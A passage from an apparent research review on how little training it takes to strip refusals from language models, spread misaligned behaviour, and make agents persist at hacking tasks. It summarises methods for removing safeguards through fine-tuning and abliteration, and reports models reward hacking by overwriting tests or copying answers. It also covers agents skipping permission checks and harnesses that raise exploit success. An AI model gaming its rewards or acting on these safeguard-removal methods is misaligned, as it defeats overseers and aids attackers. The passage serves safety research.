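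A run that is too short may make a rare behavior even rarer. When the switch appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and training cut the models' small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half. The key was still winning most games, so training strengthened the habit of using it. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the 1-in-232 level, almost exactly as predicted from the count. A tester who trains a model briefly and sees a rare behavior become rarer hasn't shown that the model lacks it. Splitting the training budget doesn't help either. One long run succeeded for 9 of 10 models, but with the same budget divided into eight fresh starts, only 3 of 10 models succeeded even once.

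The table compares the experiments so far. In the puzzle world row, the number of prompts depends on the group size.

| Run | Prompts or demonstrations | Steps or rounds | Attempts by the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Yang and colleagues, one problem | 1 | 1,860 | 1.9 million | 36% to 74% |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues, many problems | 1,209 | 1,160 | 1.2 million | 36% to 75% |
| Greenblatt and colleagues, demonstrations | 1 to 4 | Many passes | None | Most of the hidden ability on three tasks |
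| Greenblatt and colleagues, rewards | About 1,100 | 50 | 32,000 | Most of it on two tasks, little in mathematics |
| Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, standard run | 400 to 25,600 | 200 | 102,400 | All or nothing, depending on successful groups |

### What the count would mean for an agent

Suppose the threshold of 35 successful groups applied to an agent that trains in groups of 16 episodes. If the agent succeeds in a fraction p of its episodes, a group contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^16. Dividing 35 by that probability gives the number of groups needed for even odds, and multiplying the result by 16 gives the number of episodes.

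| Success rate before training | Groups with a success | Groups for even odds | Episodes for even odds | Episodes for nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97% | 36 | 580 | 1,300 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 236 | 3,800 | 8,600 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 21,900 | 350,000 | 800,000 |

An agent that already succeeds one time in five would need a few hundred episodes, which is a small run. One that succeeds once in 10,000 tries would need about 600 times as many. When successes are rare, the number of episodes is roughly 35/p, where p is the success rate, and the group size hardly matters. When successes are more frequent, large groups waste episodes. At a success rate of 1%, groups of 256 would require about 9,700 episodes instead of 3,800.

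Measured in information, the three runs in the table are much closer together. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per episode, which is 0.72 bits at a success rate of 0.2 but only about 0.0015 at 0.0001, where the answer is nearly always "failed". Multiplied by the number of episodes, this comes to roughly 420, 310 and 520 bits for the three rows. In each case the trainer tells the model only a few hundred bits about what works. What grows as success becomes rarer is the number of attempts, and so the computing, that it takes to obtain them.

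By the same arithmetic, the invented able and unable models of the previous section, which started with success rates of 1.5% and 0.03%, would need about 2,600 and 117,000 episodes to reach even odds. A tester could not tell them apart by the amount of training they need if the able model were very reluctant. If it took up only one task in 500, its success rate would also be 0.03%, and it would need as much training as the unable model. Starting from a helpful-only version largely removes this problem. If both models took up 95% of tasks, the able one would need about 610 episodes and the unable one about 12,500.

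An average success rate can also be misleading. If an agent solves ten of 100 tasks in one attempt out of ten and never solves the other ninety, its average is 1%, but 90 of every 100 groups are certain to fail. Even odds would then take about 430 groups instead of 236. Only the ten easier tasks would produce anything to reinforce, so the other ninety would improve only if what the agent learned from those ten carried over.

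These figures are a long extrapolation. The law comes from models of at most 85 million parameters in a world with a vocabulary of 108 words. A model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is more than 80 times as large as the largest of these. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues say that the threshold of about 35 is specific to their world and training recipe. They changed the recipe in twelve ways, over 910 runs. The count of groups always predicted success better than the count of attempts or problems, but the threshold moved, and some changes doubled or tripled it. They also tried their puzzle on OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary pretrained model, but it won only 60% of normal games, mostly because it kept giving invalid commands. They therefore could not test the law on it.

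The true number for a large agent could be higher or lower. The puzzle depends on one decision, whereas a successful attack on a network may involve hundreds of actions, which makes credit assignment much harder and should raise the number. But a large pretrained model may generalize better from each success. Its success rate also rises as it trains, so each later success takes fewer attempts. In the puzzle world, this effect was strongest with repeated problems, where runs did better than predicted from the count.

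The sail problem offers a rough check. Before training, the model gave the answer marked as correct in 6.3% of attempts. With 128 groups of eight attempts, about 52 groups in the first step would have contained a success, already more than 35. The model learned the problem quickly, and its success rate on it approached 100% before step 100. Training on a problem that was too hard for the model to solve raised its test score by only 9 points, while most single problems raised it by about 30. These results fit the idea that training needs some successful attempts to reinforce, but they don't show whether the threshold for a large model is 35 or 350.

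### The nearest measurements of harmful behavior

It is hard to find a published curve that shows an agent's dangerous ability rising with the number of training episodes. The closest results instead measure harmful answers in conversation or harm that an agent causes while doing harmless work.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports that the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b's rate of seriously harmful answers to reworded requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps of reinforcement learning. Models that had first been given extra training on a written set of rules reached 60% after 60 steps and had nearly caught up after 120. In a separate experiment on programming agents, training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the rate of cheating on one set of new tasks from 3% to 38%.

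The harmful stage lasted 60 steps, but each step may have included hundreds of answers. In the harmless stage of the same project, which taught the models their rules, a step typically contained 58 prompts with 16 answers each. If the harmful stage used steps of similar size, its 60 steps came to about 56,000 answers. The model also gave harmful answers 8% of the time before this stage began. At that rate, a group of 16 answers has a 74% chance of containing at least one harmful answer, so there was harmful behavior to reward from the start.

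Such runs look even smaller when measured in money. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning removed a model's refusals for as little as $20. That is alarming for a model that answers questions, but the figure doesn't apply to long agent tasks, because the price of an episode depends on its length. To use invented prices, 3,800 short answers at a tenth of a cent each to generate and score would cost $3.80, while 3,800 agent attempts on a simulated network at $5 each would cost $19,000. A well-funded group could easily pay that, though a curious individual might not.

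For agents, the nearest thing to the missing curve is in *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which plots how often agents do harm as reinforcement learning proceeds. The tasks are harmless office work with an occasional hidden hazard, such as a file the agent has no permission to change. The agent can check first, which slightly lowers its reward, or go straight ahead. Because the hazard is present in only about one case in ten, going ahead brings more reward on average, and ordinary training teaches the agent to stop checking. With Qwen3-8B, a model of 8 billion parameters, the share of hazardous cases that ended in harm rose from 31% to 86% on one benchmark, while the share of safe tasks completed rose from 65% to 86%. OLMo-3-7B showed almost the same change.

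Nobody was trying to make these agents dangerous, and the harm required no special skill. The untrained agents already skipped the check often, so training had many examples to reinforce. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can greatly strengthen a harmful disposition when the behavior is common at the start, but not how many episodes it would take to bring out a hacking skill that an agent uses once in a thousand attempts.

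## Willingness: how little training removes refusals, and how far the change spreads

Refusals are the easiest of an agent's dispositions to change, as researchers have known since 2023. In October of that year, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reported that training with less than $200 and a single GPU, the type of chip that trains and runs these models, cut the model's refusals to about 1% on two sets of harmful requests. This was despite Meta's extensive safety training, and the model's scores on two general tests of ability held up. In the same month, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that this can happen without an attacker, because training on ordinary, harmless data also weakens refusals, though less. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports that the training time needed to remove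 refusals fell from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024, when 45 minutes and under $2.50 were enough for Llama 3 70B. Anyone who has done this once can share the change as a file of less than 100 megabytes, which others can use without paying for the training.

### The price of a willing model

Those early results mostly came from supervised training. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead used reinforcement learning with a single prompt, a fairly mild request that mentioned no violence or crime. Training on it made fifteen models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, reliably more willing to carry out harmful requests, and on average the method worked better than earlier ones. The models largely kept their scores on six tests of usefulness. As with the sail problem, the model answers the single prompt many times, so the training still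 takes many episodes.

Huang and colleagues, who reported the $20 attack, measured the effect of such training on gpt-oss-20b. A second model rated the harmfulness of gpt-oss-20b's answers to three sets of requests, and the average rating rose from 1.9 to 66.6. If each of the run's 80 rounds was a single batch, gpt-oss-20b wrote about 31,000 answers during training. The reward depended only on the final answers, but its reasoning before each answer also changed, from planning a refusal to planning to comply.

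The trained model then answered a question about a type of software attack that the researchers could not find in the training data. Its reasoning included the phrase "Just give generic instructions", and its answer was roughly that. The model had stopped refusing, but the answer shows little sign of skill.

| Work | Models | Amount of training | Refusals and harmful answers | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
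| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Under $200, one GPU | Refusals fell to about 1% | Kept on two general tests |
| Russinovich and colleagues | 15 models, 7 to 20 billion parameters | One prompt, many attempts | More compliance with harmful requests | Largely kept on six tests |
| Huang and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | About 31,000 answers | Harmfulness rating rose from 1.9 to 66.6 | Not measured in this test |

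*Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, using equal computing budgets. The models trained with reinforcement learning were more likely to answer harmful questions, lost 25.2% less performance on ordinary tasks, and did 50.1% better on a test of difficult harmful tasks that call for specialist knowledge and reasoning. OpenAI also chose reinforcement learning when it tried to find out how harmful its gpt-oss models could become.

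The smaller loss makes sense if supervised training teaches a model to imitate someone else's answers, while reinforcement learning only makes some of the model's own answers more common. The 50.1% is harder to interpret because Feng and colleagues describe it in one place as an advantage over supervised training and in another as a gain by unprotected models. A model that used to refuse will also score higher once it answers, even if it has learned nothing. The figure is good evidence that reinforcement learning does less damage, but it only weakly supports the claim that it teaches new harmful skills.

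Feng and colleagues propose a defense that also tests the theory. If a reward can only strengthen behavior that turns up among a model's attempts, then a model that gives nearly the same answer to a harmful request every time should be hard to retrain. Their defense trains models to vary their answers less on such requests. It reduced the harmfulness score after an attack by 52.4%, compared with 2.7% and 10.1% for two earlier defenses. This result fits the theory, but the defense also disrupts the model's output as the attack proceeds, which may account for some of the reduction.

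### Is the ability still there when the refusals go?

An attacker can also remove refusals without any training. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) explains that in many chat models, refusal depends on a single direction in the model's internal activity, and that editing this direction out of the weights suppresses refusals while leaving most other behavior intact. This doesn't show how much training refusals can withstand, but it suggests that refusal and ability are stored separately enough for refusals to be removed while ability remains. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) supports this with a method that identified the part of the weight changes between a base model and the finished model that produces refusals but not general ability.

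*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence that a refusing model has the knowledge. Models that refused to answer geography questions could still recognize the answers in a list. The smallest amount of fine-tuning the researchers measured was enough to undo refusal training from either of two recipes, so the true minimum may be lower. In another experiment, an attack reduced refusals and the model still recognized the answers, but it remained bad at producing them. A model can therefore refuse less and keep its knowledge without becoming much more useful to an attacker. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

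*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal training makes harmful behavior less likely but leaves the underlying ability in place. It relies partly on Yue and colleagues' comparison of models before and after reinforcement learning, which didn't involve refusals, so this is an argument by analogy. The geography experiment is better evidence because it tested refusals.

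Removing an agent's refusals matters if the agent then completes more dangerous tasks. Two papers tested this by comparing ordinary models with modified versions that other people had published as having few or no refusals. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) used 30 small exercises in analyzing software flaws, with five attempts at each. *Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026), by researchers at a security company, used harder tests with real flaws. In CVE-Bench, an agent attacks web applications, and in CyberGym, it has to write an input that crashes a faulty program. The table shows how many more tasks each modified version completed than the original.

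| Model | Test | Attempts by each version | Change in successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Small exercises | 150 | +20 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Small exercises | 150 | +16 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Small exercises | 150 | −5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Small exercises | 150 | −5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | CVE-Bench | 78 | −3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | CyberGym | 120 | +2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | CVE-Bench | 78 | 0 |
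| GLM-5.3-Flash | CyberGym | 120 | +14 |

Three of the eight comparisons show a clear gain, and refusals don't seem to explain any of them. The original Gemma 4 31B never refused an exercise in David and Gervais's records. It read the right files but was much worse than the modified version at naming the faulty part of the program. The modified Gemma models were also better at ordinary programming, so whoever modified them probably changed something more general than refusals. The modified Llama model had tool failures in 124 of its 150 runs, compared with 35 for the original.

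On CyberGym, the modified GLM model succeeded 36 times and the unmodified one 22 times, a difference that is statistically significant even after correction for the four comparisons Zabihi and Pelaseyed planned. But when commercial providers ran modified and unmodified GLM models on the same 120 tasks, the unmodified one did better. Those runs may have used different weights and a different setup, so they don't refute the first result, but it is hard to rely on either result. An AI reviewer found no refusals in excerpts from 650 runs of the unmodified DeepSeek and GLM models, but the excerpts left out some of the models' text, so the reviewer may have missed some refusals.

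The simple model of success explains why so little changed. If an agent already takes up almost every task, removing its refusals can't raise its success rate much. These exercises took place in a sealed practice environment. An agent ordered to attack a real company might refuse much more often, and removing its refusals could then raise its success rate more. Some failures also had nothing to do with willingness. Neither version of either Gemma model ever succeeded on the two hardest kinds of exercise, which were to show that a flaw can be triggered and to confirm that a repair works.

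### Refusing in words and refusing to act

Most of the training results above concern models that answer questions. They may be weak evidence about agents, because refusing to explain how to do something and refusing to do it may be different dispositions.

A model that refuses a harmful request in chat may still act on it when given tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open-weight models the same harmful requests with and without tools, in finance, healthcare, education and law. Unsafe actions included asking for protected patient data and filling in a form so as to skip a required approval. Without tools, the models refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests. With tools, they took an unsafe action in 10% to 52% of the cases they had refused in chat. The requests with tools mentioned the tools by name, and this difference in wording may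 account for part of the gap.

Command R 7B has the lowest score and looks like the safest of the five agents because it seldom uses its tools. It used one on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those uses was unsafe. A more capable version that used its tools more often might well do more harm without being any more willing to.

An agent may also fail to recognize the harm. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where the hazard appeared only on the screen and not in the user's request. Open-weight models and some leading commercial ones carried out the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned first. When the request itself named the hazard, the general-purpose models among them did harm in only 1.1% to 22.0% of runs. These models could recognize the hazard when it was stated, but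 had failed to infer it from the screen. For two models built specifically to operate computers, stating the hazard in the request made little difference. Five proprietary models did harm in at most 3.6% of runs. For three of them, this was partly because they did less of everything. They finished only 24.2% to 65.5% of the matching harmless tasks, while the other models finished more than 90%.

The measured rate of unsafe behavior also depends on how the test is run. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), gpt-oss-120b made an unsafe choice in 0.9% of cases when testers placed it at a prepared decision point, but in 47.0% of live simulated tasks. For Kimi K2.6, the rates were 0% and 23.3%. A second model took an active part in the live tasks as an auditor, so the agents may have faced more pressure as well as more chances to go wrong. Still, a refusal score near 100% at a single decision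 point doesn't guarantee that a model will behave safely throughout a long task.

The objection is right about the dispositions, but it doesn't imply that agents are safer. When a model behaves differently as an agent than in chat, the agent usually does things that the model refuses to discuss in chat. Where an agent already takes up harmful tasks, training should take fewer episodes. Experiments have also found that editing refusals out of a chat model makes agents built from it more compliant, so the results above on how little training removes refusals probably apply in part to agents.

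However, refusal seems to depend on a single direction inside some models and not others. Gupta and colleagues located a refusal direction in each of their five models and found that weaker activity along it predicted unsafe actions. Restoring the activity prevented 13% to 90% of those actions, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the agent from using tools at all. In chat, removing the direction made Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 27B refuse *more* often.

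Li (2026) concludes in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that training can't make a model's actions safe, so safety has to come from limits on the agent's actions that are enforced outside the model. That is sensible advice for a company that runs its own agents, but it doesn't help when someone malicious runs an open-weight model, because that person sets the limits.

### What harmless agent training does

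Companies routinely train models to be better agents, with no harmful purpose. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) asked whether such training weakens refusals. They trained models on demonstrations of harmless web browsing or programming, then tested them on harmful tasks. The table shows the web browsing results before and after training. The fourth column is a calculation from their figures that assumes an agent completes none of the tasks it refuses.

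| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmful tasks completed | Completed, of those not refused | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% to 8% | 24% to 62% | 35% to 67% | 2% to 22% |
| GLM-4-9B | 3% to 5% | 27% to 54% | 28% to 57% | 5% to 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% to 13% | 14% to 57% | 15% to 65% | 3% to 7% |

All three agents completed at least twice as many harmful tasks after training. Hahm and colleagues present this as a loss of safety, which it would be for anyone the agents harmed, but fewer refusals don't explain most of the increase. Two of the three models refused slightly more often after training, though for GLM-4-9B the percentages are consistent with a change from two refusals to three out of 63 tasks. Qwen2.5-7B was willing to attempt nearly everything before training, but completed only one harmful task in seven because it was bad at operating a web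 browser. Training made it somewhat better at that.

Even for Llama-3.1-8B, whose refusals fell sharply, most of the increase in completed harmful tasks came from greater competence. If the model had only refused less, and had still completed 35% of the tasks it attempted, it would have finished about 32% of the harmful tasks instead of 62%. This is an exception to the claim that a little further training mainly changes dispositions, though the training used demonstrations rather than rewards.

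Refusals fell more consistently in programming. All five models that Hahm and colleagues trained refused less often and completed more harmful tasks. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through a service, refused 20% of harmful tasks before training and 3% after, while the share it completed rose from 50% to 78%. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini changed much less, with refusals falling from 40% to 37%.

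Reinforcement learning can weaken a model's underlying safety training even when the model still refuses ordinary harmful requests. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models to answer harmless factual questions with a search tool. Afterwards the models refused harmful requests as reliably as before. The Qwen model's refusal score was 92.5%, compared with 91.8% without the training. When asked about money laundering, it would refuse and search for the legal consequences instead.

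The difference appeared in a test where the model began to search before it could refuse. The original models still tended to search for something harmless. The trained models made one harmful search after another until they found an answer, and their searches had a safety score up to 69.6% lower than the original models' searches. Even without this condition, the trained Llama model made harmful searches for 57.1% of harmful requests when it could use the web.

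Yang and colleagues explain this as a conflict between safety training, which teaches a model to turn a harmful request into a harmless search, and the reward for correct answers, which favors searches that closely match the question. As training went on, the models' internal activity moved toward a harmful direction that was already present in the original models, so the reward strengthened an existing tendency. Adding a penalty for movement in that direction during training restored the original level of safety within 200 steps, without making the answers less accurate. A tester running a standard refusal test would have seen no change.

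### How far a small signal spreads

An attacker who wants a hacking agent can't train it on every harmful task it might face. So the danger of a small amount of training depends largely on how far its effects spread to other tasks.

When training removes a model's refusals for one kind of request, the change spreads easily to others. Microsoft reports that in the single-prompt experiment, gpt-oss-20b became more compliant in every category of harm on a standard benchmark, though it had trained on only one kind of request. The change also spread in the attack by Huang and colleagues, where gpt-oss-20b answered a question on a subject its training had not covered.

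Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behavior outside that task. In the best-known case, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes and builds on, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code written in response to programming requests. The models went on to write insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and disturbing replies to questions unrelated to programming. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It didn't occur when the code was secure, or when the same kind of insecure code came with an educational purpose.

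The flawed code was much the same in that last control, so learning to write bad code can't be what made the other models hostile. Those models plausibly learned something about the sort of assistant that would write such code, since slipping a security hole into a customer's program is malicious and writing the same hole for a security class is not.

Betley and colleagues used demonstrations, but reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The model learned to exploit an opponent that always leaned toward cooperation. It then behaved more selfishly in a game about sharing money, and its answers on two measures of social attitudes were more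 self-centered. These tests are still fairly similar to the training game, since they all concern how to weigh one's own interests against someone else's. The experiment doesn't show that the model would also become more willing to hack.

A 2026 experiment on two much larger models, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, suggests the opposite. The researchers gave the models many programming tasks with flawed scoring, which allowed reward hacking, or getting the reward without doing the work. For example, a model could overwrite the tests or copy the expected answers from a file. The models found such tricks without being told they existed, and gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before trying one.

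The cheating carried over to some new tasks, especially programming tasks and others where it was obvious how the score was calculated. In one task, the model could speed up a calculation by using more processors than it was allowed. It cheated more and more on this task as its training on other tasks went on, and it found a trick the researchers hadn't expected. But they found almost no change in the models' general character. On six tests for behavior such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, the scores stayed near zero, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed one test both before and after training. To try to provoke a broader change, the researchers told gpt-oss-120b during training that cheating was evil and forbidden, while still rewarding it. The model went on cheating but showed no broader change.

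They concluded that the models had learned a set of tricks and a weak tendency to use them, rather than becoming generally malicious. This description fits Khursheed and colleagues' programming agents reasonably well; their cheating also carried over to new tasks.

The choice of models probably doesn't explain why bad behavior spread so widely in some experiments and so little in this one, because both Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b became broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them on demonstrations of insecure code. The type of training may matter, since demonstrations can push a model to imitate a character quite unlike its own, while a reward works on the model's existing behavior. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Jiao and colleagues used reinforcement learning and still saw some spread.

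Another possibility is that a model needs a concept of cheating as a character trait before it can generalize from cheating. In earlier experiments that produced strong misalignment through reward hacking, Anthropic had first trained its models on documents describing the cheats. When AISI repeated the approach on open-weight models, misalignment appeared only in some runs. But Anthropic also got the effect by putting information in the prompt instead, so the documents aren't necessary. Alternatively, the training may have been too short or too concentrated on programming.

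*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) tested whether training a model to comply with harmless requests, instead of refusing them, also makes it comply with harmful ones. Compliance spread to harmful requests only if the training required a large enough change in behavior and no narrow, superficial rule fit the examples equally well. With the size of the behavior change held constant, removing the narrow rule changed compliance with harmful requests by a factor of about ten.

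This fits several of the results. In the reward-hacking experiment, the models could learn many narrow rules from the programming tasks, such as "read the test file and return what it expects", without becoming malicious in general. In the insecure-code experiment, an educational purpose provided an innocent explanation for the flaws, and models trained without it had to learn a different one.

The single-prompt result is harder to explain, because a model trained on one prompt could seemingly learn to comply with that request and no other, yet its compliance spread to other requests. Refusals may be a special case. If a model uses much the same internal mechanism to refuse every kind of request, then weakening it on one request weakens it on all of them. A habit of cheating on tests has no such shared mechanism. This is a guess, and the mixed evidence on refusal directions counts somewhat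 against it, but it would explain why willingness to answer spreads so much more easily than a drive to do harm.

Broad misalignment may also be less common than published experiments suggest, because researchers rarely publish failed attempts to produce it. Several unpublished attempts to produce it by rewarding models for cheating have reportedly failed.

A model that knows a set of exploits but has only a weak tendency to use them is less useful to an attacker than it sounds. When the reward-hacking models failed on unfamiliar tasks, it was often because they tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped. In a maze task, the model could have searched the files, found the program that calculated its reward and exploited it. It usually didn't search, but it succeeded the few times it did. The researchers suspect that a small penalty for long attempts during training may have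 contributed.

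## Persistence: agents that stop before they reach their limit

An agent that accepts a task can still abandon it halfway. A chatbot mostly decides once whether to answer. An agent faces a similar decision at every step, because at any step it can announce that it has finished or that the task can't be done. If it gives up with probability h at each step, the share of runs that reach the end of a task with n steps is

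(1 − h)^n

| Steps in the task | 5% chance of giving up at each step | 1% chance of giving up at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 13% |

The difference between a 5% and a 1% chance of quitting at each step hardly matters for a single answer. Over 20 steps, the lower rate more than doubles the share of runs that reach the end, with no change in skill. Over 200 steps, the difference largely determines whether the agent ever finishes.

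Real agents don't give up at a constant rate. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 665 runs by seven leading models on 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of the runs the agent chose to stop, typically after using about a third of its time, and it tended to stop just after submitting work for scoring. Whether an agent stops early may therefore depend more on how many times it submits work than on how many steps it takes. The constant-rate arithmetic still shows how a small tendency to stop adds up over a long task.

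### Continuing after the agent has stopped

In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) tested what agents can still do after they stop, using 41 hacking exercises from the ExploitBench benchmark. In each exercise, an agent has to turn a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into a working attack. An automatic grader checks for 16 results, ranging from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses.

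The researchers tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, without training them further, and allowed up to 2,000 turns per run. Under the benchmark's original rules, a run ends when the model replies without using a tool, for example to say that it has finished or can't make further progress. More than 90% of both models' runs ended this way. In a second set of runs, the software answered every such reply with a request to keep working. When the record of a run grew too long, the model summarized it and continued from the summary.

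With continuation, DeepSeek's average rose from 3.07 to 4.90 of the 16 results, and MiMo's from 3.02 to 5.39. The averages with and without continuation come from separate runs, and the summaries may account for some of the difference. Progress within single runs is better evidence, and the table shows how often a run achieved something new after the agent first tried to stop. The easier exercises are those in which a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had run code of its choice.

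| Model | Exercises | Runs that gained after the first stop | Average gain, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 21 easier | 34 of 61 | 2.25 |
| DeepSeek | 20 harder | 19 of 55 | 0.80 |
| MiMo | 21 easier | 41 of 62 | 2.69 |
| MiMo | 20 harder | 8 of 20 | 1.55 |

Both models gained less on the harder exercises, as expected if success is persistence multiplied by skill. The gains also shrank as runs went on. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 results between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600, by which time 42% of its turns were attempts to stop. After a cluster of these attempts, the agent achieved nothing new before the next summary or the end of the run in 96% of cases for DeepSeek and more than 99% for MiMo.

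Kang and colleagues then changed the software managing these long runs so that it restarted the agent from a fresh summary whenever attempts to stop became frequent. The summary had to record as unproven any claim that a result was impossible. On the easier exercises, DeepSeek averaged 3.51 results under the original rules, 5.95 with plain continuation and 6.65 with the new method. MiMo averaged 4.10, 6.38 and 7.62. Neither model ran code of its choice under the original rules, but with the new method DeepSeek did so in two of the 21 exercises and MiMo in five.

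That is a large change in measured ability, and it cost only about $3 per run for DeepSeek and $15 for MiMo. Both models still averaged fewer than half of the 16 results, so stopping early was only part of what held them back. The experiment covers just two models and one kind of target.

### Why agents stop

An agent may stop early because it has learned a habit of stopping, because it correctly judges that it can't complete the task, or because it reaches a limit on its budget or context (the amount of text it can take into account at once).

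Hard limits explain few of the early endings, though they are the easiest cause to identify because they appear in the record of the run. Under the original ExploitBench rules, one of DeepSeek's 123 runs hit the context limit, and nine of MiMo's hit a reply-length limit. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that handle patients' cases on their behalf, reports 1,053 incomplete runs. In 744 of them, the agent declared itself finished while required work remained, and only 219 reached the action limit. A higher action limit might help those 219 but probably not the 744.

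Context can also hold back an agent that has plenty of turns left. When Kang and colleagues made DeepSeek summarize its work after 250,000 tokens instead of 850,000, its average under their best method fell from 6.65 to 5.49. They suspect that the more frequent summaries lost information the agent needed.

It is harder to tell whether an agent that gives up could have finished the task. *ToolTurns* (2026) found that among nine agents, those that gave up more often tended to complete fewer tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Giving up could be causing the failures, but weaker agents also face more tasks that they can't do. Separating the two explanations requires making an agent continue and seeing whether it succeeds.

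Kang and colleagues' long runs allow such a check. In 83% of DeepSeek's runs and 49% of MiMo's, at least one summary declared some result impossible. After restarting from a summary of this kind, DeepSeek worked for an average of 66 turns before it next tried to stop, compared with 116 turns after other summaries. For MiMo, the averages were 81 and 109. The agents also achieved a result less often if they had declared it impossible:

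| Model | Achieved after declaring it impossible | Achieved without such a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10.6% | 21.8% |
| MiMo | 13.7% | 28.7% |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the runs with declarations, because only successes after the declaration counted for them, while the other runs got credit for success at any time. The declarations may also be a result of being stuck rather than the cause. When the researchers had DeepSeek's summaries treat such claims as unproven but left out the extra restarts, its average was 5.32, lower than the 5.95 for plain continuation, though with only 21 exercises that drop may be chance. Rewording the claims seemed to help only when combined with the restarts.

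However, the agents sometimes achieved a result after declaring it impossible. DeepSeek did this 43 times and MiMo 18 times. When an agent declares a result impossible, that is therefore some evidence that it can't achieve the result, but not proof. Even in the other cases, the agents might have succeeded with better summaries or more turns.

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) provides further evidence that models judge their own limits badly. It reports that models seldom admit that a reasoning problem is beyond them, even when their instructions encourage them to, and keep reasoning pointlessly. These were not agent tasks, but the result makes it less likely that an agent decides to stop based on a sound estimate of its chances.

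Habit explains more of the stops that Zheng and colleagues studied. When they compared runs by the same model on the same task at the same point in time, a run's score didn't predict whether the agent would stop, but a recent submission did, even one that had brought no improvement. Agents that stopped claimed in 87% of their final messages that the work was complete, and mentioned time in only 3%. Similar runs that continued from about the same score gained another 4.8 points out of 100, and 7.2 on a second benchmark, which consisted of software tasks. If the agents had weighed their prospects, they would presumably have stopped less often with this much left to gain.

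In this set of runs, stopping early also didn't mean a model was less able. The two models that stopped earliest made the least progress per hour allotted but the most per hour worked. Measuring progress per hour worked favors models that quit early, because the early hours tend to be the most productive. Even so, a ranking by final score would have made both models look less able than they were.

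Training can teach an agent to stop early. *Back to Basics* (2026) describes a web-browsing agent that practiced on short episodes of one or two basic operations. On a benchmark of whole tasks, its typical run then shrank from 40 steps to 8. When the researchers left the final "done" step out of the same training, 96% of runs used all 40 allowed actions. Yet the success rate was 22.5%, compared with 20.3% for the agent that stopped early, a difference well within chance. The agent that kept going still couldn't combine basic operations into a whole task.

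### Does a little training make agents more persistent?

Kang and colleagues didn't train any models, so their results can't show how much training it takes to make an agent persistent. The closest evidence comes from harmless search tasks. In *MTA-Agent*, Peng, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images by searching the web. Before training, 62% of its runs stopped after one or two turns. Reinforcement learning raised the average run from 2.27 turns to 4.28, and 32% of runs then used all six allowed turns. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 41% to 55%.

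This looks like the change the claim predicts, but the run wasn't small. It had about 51,000 episodes (100 steps of 64 questions, with eight attempts at each question). Comparing the start with the finish doesn't show how early the change came. The model also learned to search more consistently, using web search in 99% of runs instead of 72%, so persistence can't account for all of the improvement in its answers.

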